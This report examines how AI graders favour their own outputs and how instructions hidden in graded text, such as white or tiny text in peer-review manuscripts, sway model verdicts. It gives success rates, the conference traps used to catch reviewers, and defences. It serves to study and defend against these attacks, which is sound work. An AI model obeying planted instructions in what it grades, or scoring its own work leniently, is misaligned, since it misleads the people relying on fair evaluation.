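| Qwen3 235B | 65% | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.8 |

GPT-5's ratio is so high partly because it hardly ever passes faulty code that it didn't write. In percentage points, its self-preference is 36, less than twice Llama 4 Maverick's 20.

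GPT-5's faulty code is also harder to judge. When Pombal and colleagues looked only at tests that both GPT-5 and one other strong model had failed, the ratio was between 5 and 12, depending on the other model. This comparison controls for the difficulty of the tests but not for how hard the bugs are to spot, and GPT-5 may repeat the misunderstanding that caused its bug when it grades the code. Some favouritism probably remains, but much less than a factor of 20. On IFEval, 11 of the 12 ratios were above 1, but only two clearly so, and GPT-5's ratio of 1.47 is based on only 32 failed criteria.

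Among the open models on IFEval, rubric grading produced clearly less self-preference than pairwise grading. Rubric grading was no better than asking for a single score based on the same criteria. Listing all the criteria in one prompt gave slightly less self-preference than asking about them one at a time, and it takes fewer calls. More reasoning didn't reduce self-preference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 became more accurate on IFEval when it reasoned, but its self-preference ratio rose from 0.98 to about 1.6, with overlapping intervals.

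The team also measured the effect on models' scores in HealthBench, where many of the criteria call for judgement. They compared each grader's scores with a majority vote of five models, after adjusting for the grader's general leniency. On a 100-point scale, GPT-5 scored itself 4.6 points too high relative to that vote, and the small Gemma 3 4B scored itself 10.9 points too high. The differences for Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3 235B were close to zero. All these figures are differences from a consensus of models, not from doctors' judgements.

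Self-preference on HealthBench was stronger in conversations about emergency referrals and global health. But it did not clearly differ between criteria about accuracy, completeness and communication quality, so writing more factual criteria may not remove it.

### A grader from another family

A grader from another model family has no text of its own to recognise and should find the answers less familiar. Another model from the same maker is a poor substitute. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-5 was 12 times as likely to wrongly pass tests failed by GPT-oss-120B, OpenAI's open model, as tests failed by unrelated models. GPT-oss-120B was 9 times as likely to wrongly pass GPT-5's failures and 6 times as likely to wrongly pass its own. The ratios for the Claude and Llama models were much smaller, between 1.2 and 1.7, and on HealthBench the Llama graders graded their own family more harshly than others.

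An outside grader may be less accurate. Llama 4 Maverick marked 58% of the tests that unrelated models had failed as passed, so it missed more faults in their code than GPT-5 missed in its own. Claude Sonnet 4.5 missed only 17%. An evaluator should therefore compare outside graders on labelled items before choosing one.

Choosing a grader from a different company also doesn't guarantee separate training, because one model may have learned from the other's outputs, which can cause preference leakage. Pombal and colleagues call how to measure relatedness an open question, and there is no standard test for shared training data. A developer grading its own model knows which models supplied its training answers and can rule those out as graders. Anyone else has to rely on the grader's behaviour and on published documentation, which may not mention training on another model's outputs.

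An evaluator can check a proposed grader using gold-labelled answers from several makers' models. The evaluator measures how often the grader passes each maker's bad answers, then does the same with a second grader from a third family. If the proposed grader is unusually lenient towards one maker and the second grader isn't, it is a poor choice for grading that maker's models, whatever the cause. The check can miss a link between the proposed grader and a maker if both graders learned from the same source.

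### Panels and shared errors

A panel of graders reduces errors by outvoting individual mistakes. Suppose three graders are each wrong on 20% of items. If their errors are independent, two or more are wrong on 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4% of items, so a majority vote roughly halves the error rate. If they are always wrong on the same items, the majority is still wrong on 20%.

The same applies to average scores. If each of k graders has an error with variance v, and the errors of any two graders have a correlation of r, then

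variance of the average = v(1 − r)/k + v × r.

Adding graders reduces the independent part of their error but not the part they share. If the errors of k graders have an average correlation of r, the panel is equivalent to k / (1 + (k − 1)r) independent graders. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.206 among the errors of ten open models on RewardBench, which makes them equivalent to about 3.5 independent graders. At that correlation, a hundred graders would be equivalent to only 4.7. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine graders with an average correlation of 0.391 were equivalent to 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas we would expect fewer than one such item if their errors were independent.

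Choosing graders from different model families reduces their shared errors less than one might hope. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that family, prompt style and training seed offered no simple explanation for these errors, although family did matter on one dataset. An evaluator with labelled items can directly measure how correlated the graders' errors are and stop adding graders when another would add little information.

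Panels are more promising for reducing self-preference than for reducing general error, because each grader favours different text. Pombal and colleagues combined the five graders in the table by majority vote, so GPT-5's lenient verdicts on its own code affected the result only when at least two other graders made the same mistake. The ratio for GPT-5's code fell from 20.2 to 4.2, and the ratio for Claude Sonnet 4.5's code fell from 1.8 to 1.3. GPT-5's remaining ratio may partly reflect difficulty, since the whole panel finds its bugs hard to spot. On IFEval, where there was less bias to remove, none of the five changes was clearly different from zero.

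The team's regression predicts the average self-preference of a panel's members when they grade alone, not the self-preference of the panel, and more accurate members had more self-preference. It therefore doesn't show the team's claim that panels work because their members are accurate and, to a lesser extent, because they come from a mix of model families.

A panel of five similarly priced graders costs about five times as much as one. Disagreement among the graders is also a useful warning sign, because removing criteria on which graders often disagreed reduced self-preference on IFEval. But removing those criteria also removes hard cases, so it is safer to have people grade them.

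### Separate verdicts on several dimensions

A pairwise grader can compare two answers on several criteria before choosing a winner. Yang and colleagues had graders pick the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the answer chosen on most of the five won. The idea is that a familiar style may sway an overall impression but is less likely to sway every comparison.

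They report that this reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average, but they tested only four graders, all of which began with a strong bias. LongCat-Flash-Chat's self-preference fell by 69.9%, from 0.307 to about 0.09. For the other three (DeepSeek-V3.2 and two Gemma 3 models), the average reduction was therefore only about 10% to 19%, depending on how the team calculated the overall average. Asking for a written explanation before an overall verdict sometimes made the bias slightly worse.

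The method's baseline is also unclear. One part of the paper describes it as separate scores for each answer, but its figures match the earlier measurements, which used a single pairwise choice. Two other models had judged which answers were equally good, so the result doesn't show that the method agrees more closely with people.

The method needs only a new prompt, but it costs more to run because it produces more text. The graders could still pick out clearly better answers about as well as before. But under the voting rule, an answer that is more relevant, deeper and clearer wins by three votes to two even if it is less accurate and less logical. For medical or legal advice, a serious error should probably override the vote.

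### Adjusting ratings towards the panel's consensus

Instead of running a panel every time, a team can use one to learn a correction for each grader. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *UDA*, did this for Elo ratings, a system from chess in which each result moves a player's rating:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result).

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K, normally fixed, scales the change in rating. UDA (Unsupervised Debiasing Alignment) trains a small neural network to set K for each comparison and to replace the win or loss with a fraction. The network is given numerical representations of the two answers and of the grader's own answer to the same question, so it can detect when the grader has picked the answer that resembles its own. Training moves each grader's ratings towards the average of all the graders' ratings, without using human labels.

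Zhang and colleagues trained the network on verdicts by ten graders on 500 prompts from Arena-Hard, then tested it with the same graders on 100 new prompts. The average correlation between a grader's ratings and the human ones rose from 0.65 to 0.81. But averaging the ten graders' unadjusted ratings gave a correlation of 0.89, so averaging is the better choice for a team that has all ten sets of verdicts. UDA could be worthwhile for a team that pays for the panel once and then runs a single grader, though that grader must also write its own answer to every question.

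Moving graders' ratings toward their average can make an accurate grader less accurate. Suppose three graders' ratings of a model are wrong by +60, −30 and 0 points, so the average is wrong by +10. Moving each rating halfway to the average leaves errors of +35, −10 and +5. The total error, ignoring sign, falls from 90 to 50, but the rating that was correct is now wrong. If all three ratings had been wrong by +30, the adjustment would have left them unchanged. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge both problems and name GPT-4o as a good grader that the method may over-correct.

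When the researchers tried the network without information about the grader's own answer, the graders agreed with each other even more closely, but their average correlation with people fell to 0.51, below where it had started. Closer agreement within a panel is therefore not evidence that its verdicts have improved.

### Rewording the answers

Rewording changes the text being graded instead of the grader. Mahbub and Feng had Llama 3.3 70B pick two words in the grader's own answer and replace them with synonyms, avoiding words that appeared in the question. This made graders, especially the more capable ones, worse at recognising their own answers.

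Graders may show less favouritism when they don't recognise their own answers. Pombal and colleagues asked nine open graders which LiveCodeBench answers were their own. The graders' ratio was 1.88 for their own answers that they recognised and 0.72 for those they didn't. This is only a correlation, and graders may be more likely to identify code as their own when it looks correct to them.

In the earlier experiments, self-preference fell at first but returned as the rewording became more thorough. A thorough rewrite may also correct a mistake, add one or make a muddled answer clear, so the grader no longer marks what the user would see. If clarity or tone is part of the mark, rewording removes some of what the evaluator wants to measure. Rewording also requires an extra model call for each answer, and someone has to check a sample for changes in meaning.

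Rewording is more useful as a diagnostic. If a ranking changes when another model rewords every answer, style was probably influencing the verdicts.

### Medical questions

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues measured self-preference among newer models on questions where a wrong ranking could affect patients. Eight models from four families answered 620 questions that practising US doctors had submitted to OpenEvidence, a medical search service. Each model then scored all eight answers to every question on five criteria, including accuracy and completeness, and ranked them from best to worst. The answers appeared without model names and in random order.

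The main measure compares the rank a grader gives its own answer with the average rank the other seven graders give that answer. On average, graders placed their own answers 1.22 positions higher than the others did. The first two columns of figures below follow from the published average ranks and differences.

| Model | Average rank from the other seven graders | Rank it gives itself | Difference |
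|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.97 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.6 | 1.4 | 2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 4.1 | 2.8 | 1.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.5 | 3.8 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.7 | 1.7 | 2.94 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.7 | 4.0 | 0.68 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 6.6 | 5.9 | 0.73 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 7.0 | 6.7 | 0.32 |

The differences are not fully comparable. Claude Opus 5 could hardly have scored higher than 0.97, because the others already ranked it near the top. For a model that the others ranked near the bottom, guessing can again look like favouritism, because a grader that ranked at random would place its own answer at 4.5 on average. This could explain the Qwen results, which Ansari and colleagues treat as clear evidence of bias. It can't explain the GPT-5.6 Sol result, because that model's answers already ranked near the middle.

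Neither hiding the models' names nor using the five criteria made much difference. On a subset of 200 questions, showing the names lowered the average bias from 1.24 to 1.15 positions, so hiding them gave no protection. On 100 questions without the criteria, the average was 1.26. This second result is weak evidence about yes-or-no rubrics, because the criteria were broad scales from 0 to 5 and the ranking didn't have to follow the scores. In 200 simulated consultations the bias was smaller, between 0.53 and 0.62 positions, with no clear trend as the conversations grew longer.

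Doctors had not finished reviewing the answers, so nobody can yet say which grader's rankings were right. A grader that favors detailed sourcing, for example, will both write and reward well-sourced answers, and doctors might prefer those answers too. Even so, each grader ranked its own answers higher than the other graders ranked them, so the choice of grader matters. It matters particularly because OpenAI's models showed the largest differences and, according to a review the researchers cite, are the most common graders in medical benchmarks.

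Ansari and colleagues recommend using panels of graders from several model families and reporting each grader's results separately, but they didn't test either remedy. Their data show that self-preference doesn't cancel out when every contestant is also a grader, because some models favor themselves more than others. With all eight graders, GPT-5.6 Sol comes fourth, just ahead of Claude Sonnet 5 (average ranks of 4.30 and 4.39). Without each model's vote for itself, Sonnet overtakes Sol.

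Removing those votes would still leave any preferences the graders share. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a ranking 1.3 places higher, and only the doctors' review could show whether the extra material was useful.

### Which options to try first

To rank rival models, the evaluator should start with tests that a computer can run, wherever the task allows them. For everything else, each pair of models needs graders related to neither. With two graders from each of four families, a contest between two of the families leaves four neutral graders. The same panel grades both models, so differences in strictness between graders don't matter. The evaluator should publish each grader's ranking as well as the combined one, and treat two models as tied if their order depends on the grader. If no accurate neutral grader exists, the money is better spent on human labels for every model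 than on a larger panel.

When a developer grades its own model during training, self-preference can do more harm. Pombal and colleagues expect it to speed up reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn high scores without doing the task better, though they haven't tested this. Executable tests are again the first choice. The second is a single accurate grader with narrow criteria, from another model family that supplied none of the training data. Training can require so many verdicts that using a panel is practical only for a sample of them. The developer should keep at least one other grader and some human-labelled items out of training. If the training grader's scores keep rising while the held-out grader's stay flat, the model is probably learning the training grader's preferences.

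When a team follows one product over time, a consistent grader matters more than a neutral one, because a constant self-preference bonus doesn't affect the trend. The team should first fix the grader's version, prompt and criteria, and keep a set of old answers to grade again whenever any of them changes. The next priority is an unrelated grader, because the bonus stops being constant when the product switches to a different model. If GPT-5 is the grader and the product moves to GPT-5, the HealthBench result suggests that the product's score could rise by nearly five points with no real improvement. When a provider retires the grader, the team should grade the stored answers with both the old and new versions before joining the two series of scores. A panel is the last resort, because each extra member is another model that the provider may change or withdraw.

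## How instructions inside the graded text change the verdict

Choosing a grader from an unrelated model family reduces favouritism but doesn't protect against embedded instructions. Every model family is vulnerable to these to some degree because of the way language models receive their own instructions.

### One stream of tokens

A language model receives the marking scheme and the essay as one sequence of tokens, whereas a human examiner gets them from different sources and can easily tell them apart. The model processes the sequence with an operation called attention, which weights earlier tokens by how relevant they seem and combines them. Attention handles tokens from the marking scheme and the essay in the same way, and nothing in it forces the model to treat the essay only as text to grade and not as instructions to follow.

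Chat systems put special markers around the developer's instructions and the user's message, and developers train models to give some instructions priority over others. These measures don't guarantee that a model will ignore instructions in the text it grades, because the markers are tokens too and the trained behavior can fail. The markers also don't help when a reviewer pastes a paper into the same message as the request to review it. Database software can guarantee that a customer's name never runs as a command because it passes names and commands separately, but a language model receives instructions and text together as one sequence of tokens.

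The grader can't skip every command, because it has to understand the text to grade it. Recipes and directions, for example, consist mostly of commands. The grader has to work out from context which commands apply to it, and a writer can make that context misleading. A user who addresses a safety screen relies on the same weakness.

Suppose a grader would give a weak answer a p(YES) of 0.30 and fail it. The writer then adds a request for a pass. Because p(YES) now depends on the request too, it rises to 0.80, and the grader prints "yes". The evaluator can't tell from this verdict that p(YES) was originally 0.30, and has to grade the answer again without the request to find out.

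### Orders, finished verdicts and claims

The simplest kind of embedded text gives an order. It asks for a particular mark, or tells the grader to disregard its criteria.

Other text imitates the end of the task. It may suggest that the graded material has ended and the operator is speaking again, or it may supply a finished verdict in a grader's voice. A model that predicts likely continuations will often repeat a verdict that already appears in its prompt, even without an order to do so, just as GPT-4 repeated the wrong total of $295 in the 2023 arithmetic example.

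A writer can also claim authority or quality, such as by saying that experts have checked the answer. Such claims are harder to forbid, because honest writers make them too and human graders also respond to them. The experiments on peer review have mostly tested orders and ready-made verdicts, sometimes mixed with praise, so they give little evidence about the effect of claims alone.

### Hidden text in manuscripts

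Peer review of research papers provides the best-documented cases. In July 2025 the newspaper *Nikkei Asia* reported that authors had hidden instructions to AI reviewers in 17 preprints, which are papers posted online before formal publication. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Some researchers are hiding secret messages in their papers*, the lead authors came from 14 institutions in eight countries, and most of the papers were in computer science. Lin (2026), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, searched the preprint server arXiv on 7 July 2025 and found 18 such preprints.

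Ten of the 18 manuscripts contained only a request for a positive review. Three had an instruction to recommend acceptance, and two had both. The other three contained a long outline, formatted like reviewing guidelines, of the strengths to praise and the trivial weaknesses to mention.

Readers missed these instructions because a PDF file stores the code for each character separately from its font, size, colour and position. A program that displays the page draws the hidden letters in white on a white background, or too small to notice. A program that extracts the text usually copies the character codes and ignores the colour and size, so the hidden sentence reaches the model looking like any other. A font can also display a character's code as a different letter, so that a person sees a harmless notice where the extracted text contains an instruction.

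Whether hidden text reaches the model depends on the software that opens the file. Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, found that ChatGPT and two common PDF extraction methods passed both white and tiny text to the model. Google's Gemini website and a tool that read the pages as images did not. But Gemini's protection may cover only some formats, since it followed white text in almost every manuscript in a medical study that used Word files.

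*Hidden AI prompt in academic papers proves effective*, from Cursor, the news site of Eindhoven University of Technology, reports that one author told *Nikkei* the practice was inappropriate and withdrew his paper, while another called it a defence against "lazy reviewers" who should not be using AI. *Detecting LLM-generated peer reviews* (Rao, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that reviewers had AI assistance with at least 15.8% of reviews for ICLR 2024, a large machine-learning conference. If those reviews were spread at random, about half of all papers with four reviews received at least one of them. Some of these reviewers may have used AI only to polish their prose.

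Lin rejects the defence that the hidden texts were traps for reviewers. A real trap would expose the reviewer without helping the author, for example by making the model review a different paper, but all 18 hidden texts favoured the author. An author whose trap worked would also have to report a reviewer who had just recommended the paper. Lin classes hiding such texts as a questionable research practice, a category that doesn't require proof of intent. Lin also notes that many of the texts were nearly identical, which suggests that authors copied them from each other.

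The 18 cases are a minimum, since authors could hide text in a confidential submission and remove it before posting the paper publicly. In July 2025 Lin found no examples on four other preprint servers, including SSRN, or in journals. By November 2026 there were examples on SSRN and in journals. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) describes an SSRN preprint with a tiny instruction inside a figure, in the same colour as the graph, and a biomechanics paper that Taylor & Francis has retracted. Tomorrow's Publisher's *Retracted paper exposes how hidden prompts can sway AI peer review* (2026) reports that the biomechanics paper's authors confirmed adding the instruction to a revised version. Techdirt reported in August 2026 that a litigant without a lawyer had also hidden instructions in legal filings.

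Publishers had no common policy on machine reviewing when the first cases appeared. Lin cites figures showing that, of the top 100 medical journals, 46% banned it, 32% allowed limited use and 22% gave no guidance. Elsevier prohibited it, while Springer Nature and Wiley allowed some assistance if reviewers disclosed it. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) reports that ICLR's rules for 2026 class hidden instructions to models as research misconduct. ICLR also holds reviewers responsible for whatever a model writes for them, even if hidden text influenced it. Another conference, AAAI, began giving every paper an official AI review, without a score, alongside the human ones.

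### Instructions planted by conferences

In 2026 the organisers of ICML, another large machine-learning conference, used hidden instructions to catch reviewers. They had assigned some reviewers, all of whom had agreed to it, to a policy that banned all use of language models. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues explain in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) that the organisers drew two phrases at random for each paper from a list of 170,000 and hid in the PDF an instruction to include both in the review. The chance of drawing any given pair was below one in ten billion, so a review that contained both phrases had almost certainly come from a model.

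The method flagged 795 reviews by 506 reviewers who were subject to the ban, about 1% of all reviews at the conference. A person checked each one. The organisers estimated the probability of even one false accusation at 0.0001. They deleted the reviews and rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions, because a designated reviewer for each paper had broken the ban.

Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the method catches mainly careless reviewers who upload the PDF and paste the result. Dudík (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, suggests that it may miss many others. In an anonymous survey after the conference, 22.5% of responding reviewers under the ban admitted using a language model, whereas the 506 flagged reviewers were about 3% of all 17,000. The comparison is loose because the 17,000 included reviewers who were not under the ban, and the survey also counted uses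 that would never put the two phrases into a review.

The organisers had also randomly assigned some papers and reviewers to one of two policies, which either allowed limited use of language models or banned it. The choice of policy made almost no difference to scores or final decisions. This is mildly reassuring about ordinary use, but many reviewers ignored the ban, which weakens the comparison, and the experiment did not test instructions to give a better verdict.

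NeurIPS, a third machine-learning conference, planted instructions too, and some reviewers objected. One reviewer, Sören Auer, first rejected a paper because he thought its authors had hidden the text, but withdrew the objection after finding similar text in a second paper (The Transmitter, *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews*, 2026). The organisers told reviewers who noticed the instructions not to penalise the papers, but a reviewer who said nothing might still have penalised one.

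### A higher score and a changed decision

On ICLR's scale, 5 means borderline reject and 6 means borderline accept. A raised score is weak evidence of a changed decision, because a paper can go from 3 to 5 and still have a recommendation to reject.

Keuper had ten models review 1,000 papers submitted to ICLR 2024 and counted any rating of 6 or more as a recommendation to accept. The models reviewed the papers first with no added text, then with text that praised the paper and asked for high scores, and then with text that did the opposite. Human reviewers gave ratings of 6 or more in 43% of their reviews. The results for five of the models show the range.

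| Model | No added text | Favourable text | Unfavourable text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 54% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 100% | 0% |
| Mistral Medium | 99% | 100% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14% | 17% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 6% | 5% | 5% |

Favourable text seems to have little effect on Gemini and Mistral, but only because they accepted nearly everything anyway. The unfavourable text shows how strongly the added sentences controlled the verdict. More than half of the reviews from the two models that hardly reacted contained ratings that don't exist on the ICLR scale, such as 4. These models were bad at following instructions of any kind, so they were probably not resisting the added sentences.

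Keuper put the added text before the paper in the message. A reviewer's own request could appear in the same place, so little indicated that the text came from the paper's author. This placement is realistic for text hidden above a title, but the effect may be smaller for text deep inside a paper.

In *Give a Positive Review Only*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested instructions copied from the manuscripts that Lin had found. They hid each one on the last page of 100 papers submitted to ICLR 2025 and had five models review every paper three times. Human reviewers had rated these papers 5.12 on average. The models' average ratings were:

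| Hidden text | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-5 | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.03 | 7.06 | 5.73 | 6.38 | 6.07 |
| Order to be positive | 6.92 | 7.73 | 5.78 | 7.58 | 8.45 |
| Request to accept | 7.07 | 7.99 | 6.55 | 7.17 | 6.96 |
| Both | 8.94 | 9.86 | 5.93 | 7.84 | 9.61 |
| Imitation of guidelines | 7.71 | 8.45 | 6.97 | 7.19 | 9.05 |

DeepSeek's rating rose by up to 2.80 points and GPT-5's by at most 1.24. But DeepSeek's average was already above 6, so many of its recommendations would have been favourable anyway. GPT-5's smaller rise moved its average across the acceptance threshold. The averages don't show how many individual papers crossed that threshold, but the model whose scores rose most isn't necessarily the one whose decisions changed most often.

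The combined text also affected GPT-5 less than the request to accept did alone. Zhou and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 had been trained to resist the order to ignore earlier instructions, so including that order made the rest of the text less effective. The imitation of guidelines contained no such order. Automated search can also produce inputs that reverse graders' verdicts, and in this study it brought some models' ratings close to the maximum.

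As a defence, the team had DeepSeek look for planted instructions before scoring. It found 99 out of 100, and the average rating fell from 10.00 to 7.27, close to the normal 7.06. But 25 papers stayed more than 1.5 points above their normal rating, and 17 fell more than 1.5 points below it. When a model wrote new instructions designed to escape notice, DeepSeek found only 24 out of 100.

Two medical studies measured decisions directly. Choi, Jun and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Text Injection and Peer Review by AI Models*, hid a finished recommendation in four versions of one urology paper, three of which contained deliberate flaws. Three small, older models almost never recommended acceptance without the hidden text and almost always did with it. When the prompt demanded strict criticism, GPT-4o mini still raised its scores, but it recommended minor revisions instead of acceptance. The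 other two models accepted every version. (Lin had found in an informal test that hidden text had no effect when the prompt asked for a negative review.)

The hidden text also made the reviews miss more flaws, so an editor who ignored the model's recommendation and relied on its list of problems would still have been misled. The share of reviews that found every planted flaw fell from 18.9% to 8.5%, and for flaws in the methods it fell from 56.3% to 25.6%.

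*Susceptibility of large language models to hidden nudge injection* (Tomazini, Bianchini and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 180 real medical manuscripts. The models first recommended acceptance or rejection, then reviewed the same file with a hidden instruction to recommend the opposite. They changed their recommendation in 84.4% of cases overall, ranging from 57.2% for Claude Opus 4 to 100% for DeepSeek-V3. When the prompt told them to disregard any recommendation inside the manuscript, they still changed their own in 76.8% of cases.

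Most of these changes were from acceptance to rejection, which an author would not want. The models had accepted 643 of the 720 manuscripts (180 per model), so the hidden text usually asked for rejection. The published counts allow a separate calculation for each direction.

| Hidden text asked for | Cases | Changed, ordinary prompt | Changed, prompt with warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection | 643 | 86% | 81% |
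| Acceptance | 77 | 75% | 40% |

The warning seems to have helped much more against favourable text, although Tomazini and colleagues conclude that it made no meaningful difference overall. There were only 77 cases, and the models reviewed each clean manuscript once. Since they accepted most manuscripts, they might have accepted some of the 77 on a second attempt without hidden text. Chance is much less likely to explain the changes from acceptance to rejection.

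Models sometimes reported the hidden text and still followed it. After the warning, DeepSeek reported the text in 61% of manuscripts but changed its recommendation in 99%. Claude reported it in nearly all of them and still changed its recommendation in 39%. An evaluator therefore has to check whether embedded instructions change a grader's verdicts, as well as how often the grader detects them.

### What has changed in newer models

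Li, Xiong and colleagues repeated this kind of test with 12 models, some of them released in 2026, and 898 papers from ICLR and NeurIPS. They used a font that showed readers a harmless notice, while the extracted text contained a direct order to ignore earlier instructions and be positive. They looked only at papers that a model had rated below 8 without the order, and counted how many ratings rose and how many reached 8. The last column of the ICLR 2023 results is calculated from the published percentages.

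| Model | Rated below 8 at first | Of these, rating rose | Of these, reached 8 | Share of all papers lifted to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (2024) | 69.7% | 91.9% | 91.9% | 64% |
| GPT-5-mini (2025) | 78.7% | 10.2% | 8.1% | 6% |
| GPT-5.4 (2026) | 88.0% | 8.0% | 4.9% | 4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (2025) | 52.7% | 13.3% | 7.6% | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) | 26.3% | 76.0% | 70.9% | 19% |
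| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (2026) | 28.4% | 73.6% | 71.3% | 20% |
| Qwen3.5-9B (2026) | 6.3% | 52.6% | 47.4% | 3% |

The effect of embedded instructions has shrunk greatly in OpenAI's models but persisted in Google's Flash models. Qwen3.5-9B followed the instruction about half the time, but this raised the scores of only 3% of all papers because the model had already rated nearly everything 8 or higher. Those high ratings are a separate problem, and a more serious one for anyone who wants to tell good papers from bad.

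Counting papers that reach 8 is also an imperfect way to measure changed decisions. It misses a paper that moves from 5 to 6, which crosses ICLR's borderline, and includes one that moves from 6 to 8, which was already on the favourable side. GPT-5.4-mini never reached 8 in any of the three sets of papers, but it raised its ratings for 8% to 22% of the papers it had rated below 8, and some of those may have crossed the borderline.

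GPT-5-mini gave very different results in this study and Keuper's. Favourable text raised its acceptance rate from 54% to 100% in Keuper's experiment, but here the order raised its rating for only about 10% to 20% of the lower-rated papers. The different thresholds can't explain why so few ratings rose at all. The wording is a more likely reason, since Keuper's text did not tell the model to ignore anything, and Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-5 resisted orders that did. The prompts and papers also differed, so settling this would require comparing the two texts directly.

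ICML's results support the same conclusion. In tests shortly before the 2026 submission deadline, most leading models followed the organisers' hidden instructions more than 80% of the time. A request to include two phrases doesn't look like cheating or conflict with writing a review, so a model trained to refuse suspicious instructions may still follow it. The newer models seem to have learned to resist familiar attacks without learning to treat a document purely as data. If they learn to do that, conferences will no longer be able to use hidden instructions to catch reviewers who use models to write reviews.

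## Testing and protecting a grader against embedded instructions

To tell whether an embedded instruction works on a grader, an evaluator has to run the grader on the same texts with and without the instruction. A wrong pass on a text that contains the instruction doesn't prove that it worked, because every grader passes some bad texts and most change a few verdicts when they grade the same texts twice.

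### A paired test

Suppose experts and the grader have both failed the same 200 texts. The evaluator regrades the texts unchanged, and 4 now pass, a rerun flip rate of 2%. The evaluator then plants an instruction in each text and grades them again, and 16 pass, or 8%. The effect of the instruction is the difference, 6 percentage points. With 200 texts, the 95% interval runs from about 2 to 10 points, so the test shows that the instruction works but gives only a rough idea of how often.

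Published success rates are often calculated without the second run on the clean text. Li, Filippov and colleagues (2026), in *Important You should give me full credits!*, planted text in student answers to 30 questions and counted a success whenever the score rose. With a warning in the prompt, one type of planted text succeeded 3.3% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.6, although the average score fell. Most of those successes were probably ordinary variation in scoring. A planted instruction also makes a text longer, so grading another copy with a harmless sentence of similar length in its place is also useful.

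The same method can test a defence. Suppose a defence cuts the 16 passes to 5, which is close to the rerun rate, but also fails 9 of 200 good texts that passed before. It prevents a wrong pass on 5.5% of the bad texts that carry an instruction and causes a wrong failure on 4.5% of good texts. Whether that is worthwhile also depends on the sizes of the two groups, which are rarely equal. If 6,000 of 10,000 texts are good and 200 of the 4,000 bad ones carry an instruction, the defence prevents 11 wrong passes and causes 270 wrong failures. It is then worth having only if a wrong pass does about 25 times as much harm as a wrong failure. If 2,000 bad texts carried an instruction, it would prevent 110 wrong passes, and a wrong pass would need to do only about 2.5 times as much harm.

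In general, this defence is worthwhile when

(bad texts with an instruction) × 0.055 × (harm of a wrong pass) > (good texts) × 0.045 × (harm of a wrong failure).

The evaluator should also grade the good texts again without the defence, since some of the nine might have failed without it too. The number of texts with embedded instructions is the hardest figure to estimate, so it makes sense to repeat the calculation for several values.

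### From the file to the verdict

The first defence is to check the file before the grader receives it. Software turns each page into an image, reads the image with text recognition and compares the result with the text extracted from the file. It then removes or flags any words that appear only in the extracted text. This should catch the white, tiny and disguised text that authors have hidden in manuscripts, along with the instructions that conferences plant to catch reviewers. It doesn't catch visible instructions, and it can't check an answer typed into a box, which has no page to compare. Text recognition also makes mistakes, especially with formulas and tables, and some files contain invisible text for good reasons, such as image descriptions for blind readers. A team therefore needs to run the comparison on ordinary files to see how much harmless text it removes.

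The next step is to put tags around the graded text in the prompt and add a rule that nothing between them is an instruction. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) suggests such precautions after an experiment with a simple, unprotected prompt. In that experiment, a planted instruction raised the essays' scores by an average of 6.43 points out of 27, and by at least 2 points in every case.

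Tags and rules are easy to add, but they may achieve very little. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) compares eight defences for graders of machine translation, averaged over six translation directions. The results for five of them follow, with the undefended rate calculated from the published differences.

| Defence | Attacks that still succeed | Ordinary performance kept |
|---|---|---|
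| None | 59.7% | 100% |
| Tags around the graded text | 61.1% | 93.4% |
| Warning in the prompt | 61.8% | 93.0% |
| Language model as detector | 27.3% | 66.7% |
| Filter for high-perplexity text | 27.7% | 43.3% |
| Splitting words into unusual tokens | 16.8% | 29.7% |

For the detector and the filter, the last column is the share of harmless texts they accept. For the other defences, it measures how well they preserve the scores of harmless texts. The paper names the detector as the best compromise, but it gives attacks and lost performance equal weight. A detector that rejects a third of harmless texts would be unusable in most exams.

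Warnings worked better in the experiment with student answers. They reduced the success of two of the three types of planted text and changed the scores of honest answers by less than 1% on average. The success rate across the three types was still 16% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and between 44% and 63% for the other four graders. The position of the warning may matter. In Qwen3-4B, a warning placed before the student's answer reduced attention to the planted text by 54.5%, while two warnings placed after it reduced attention by about 28% and 32%. However, attention is only an indirect measure of the planted text's influence, and the warnings also differed in wording.

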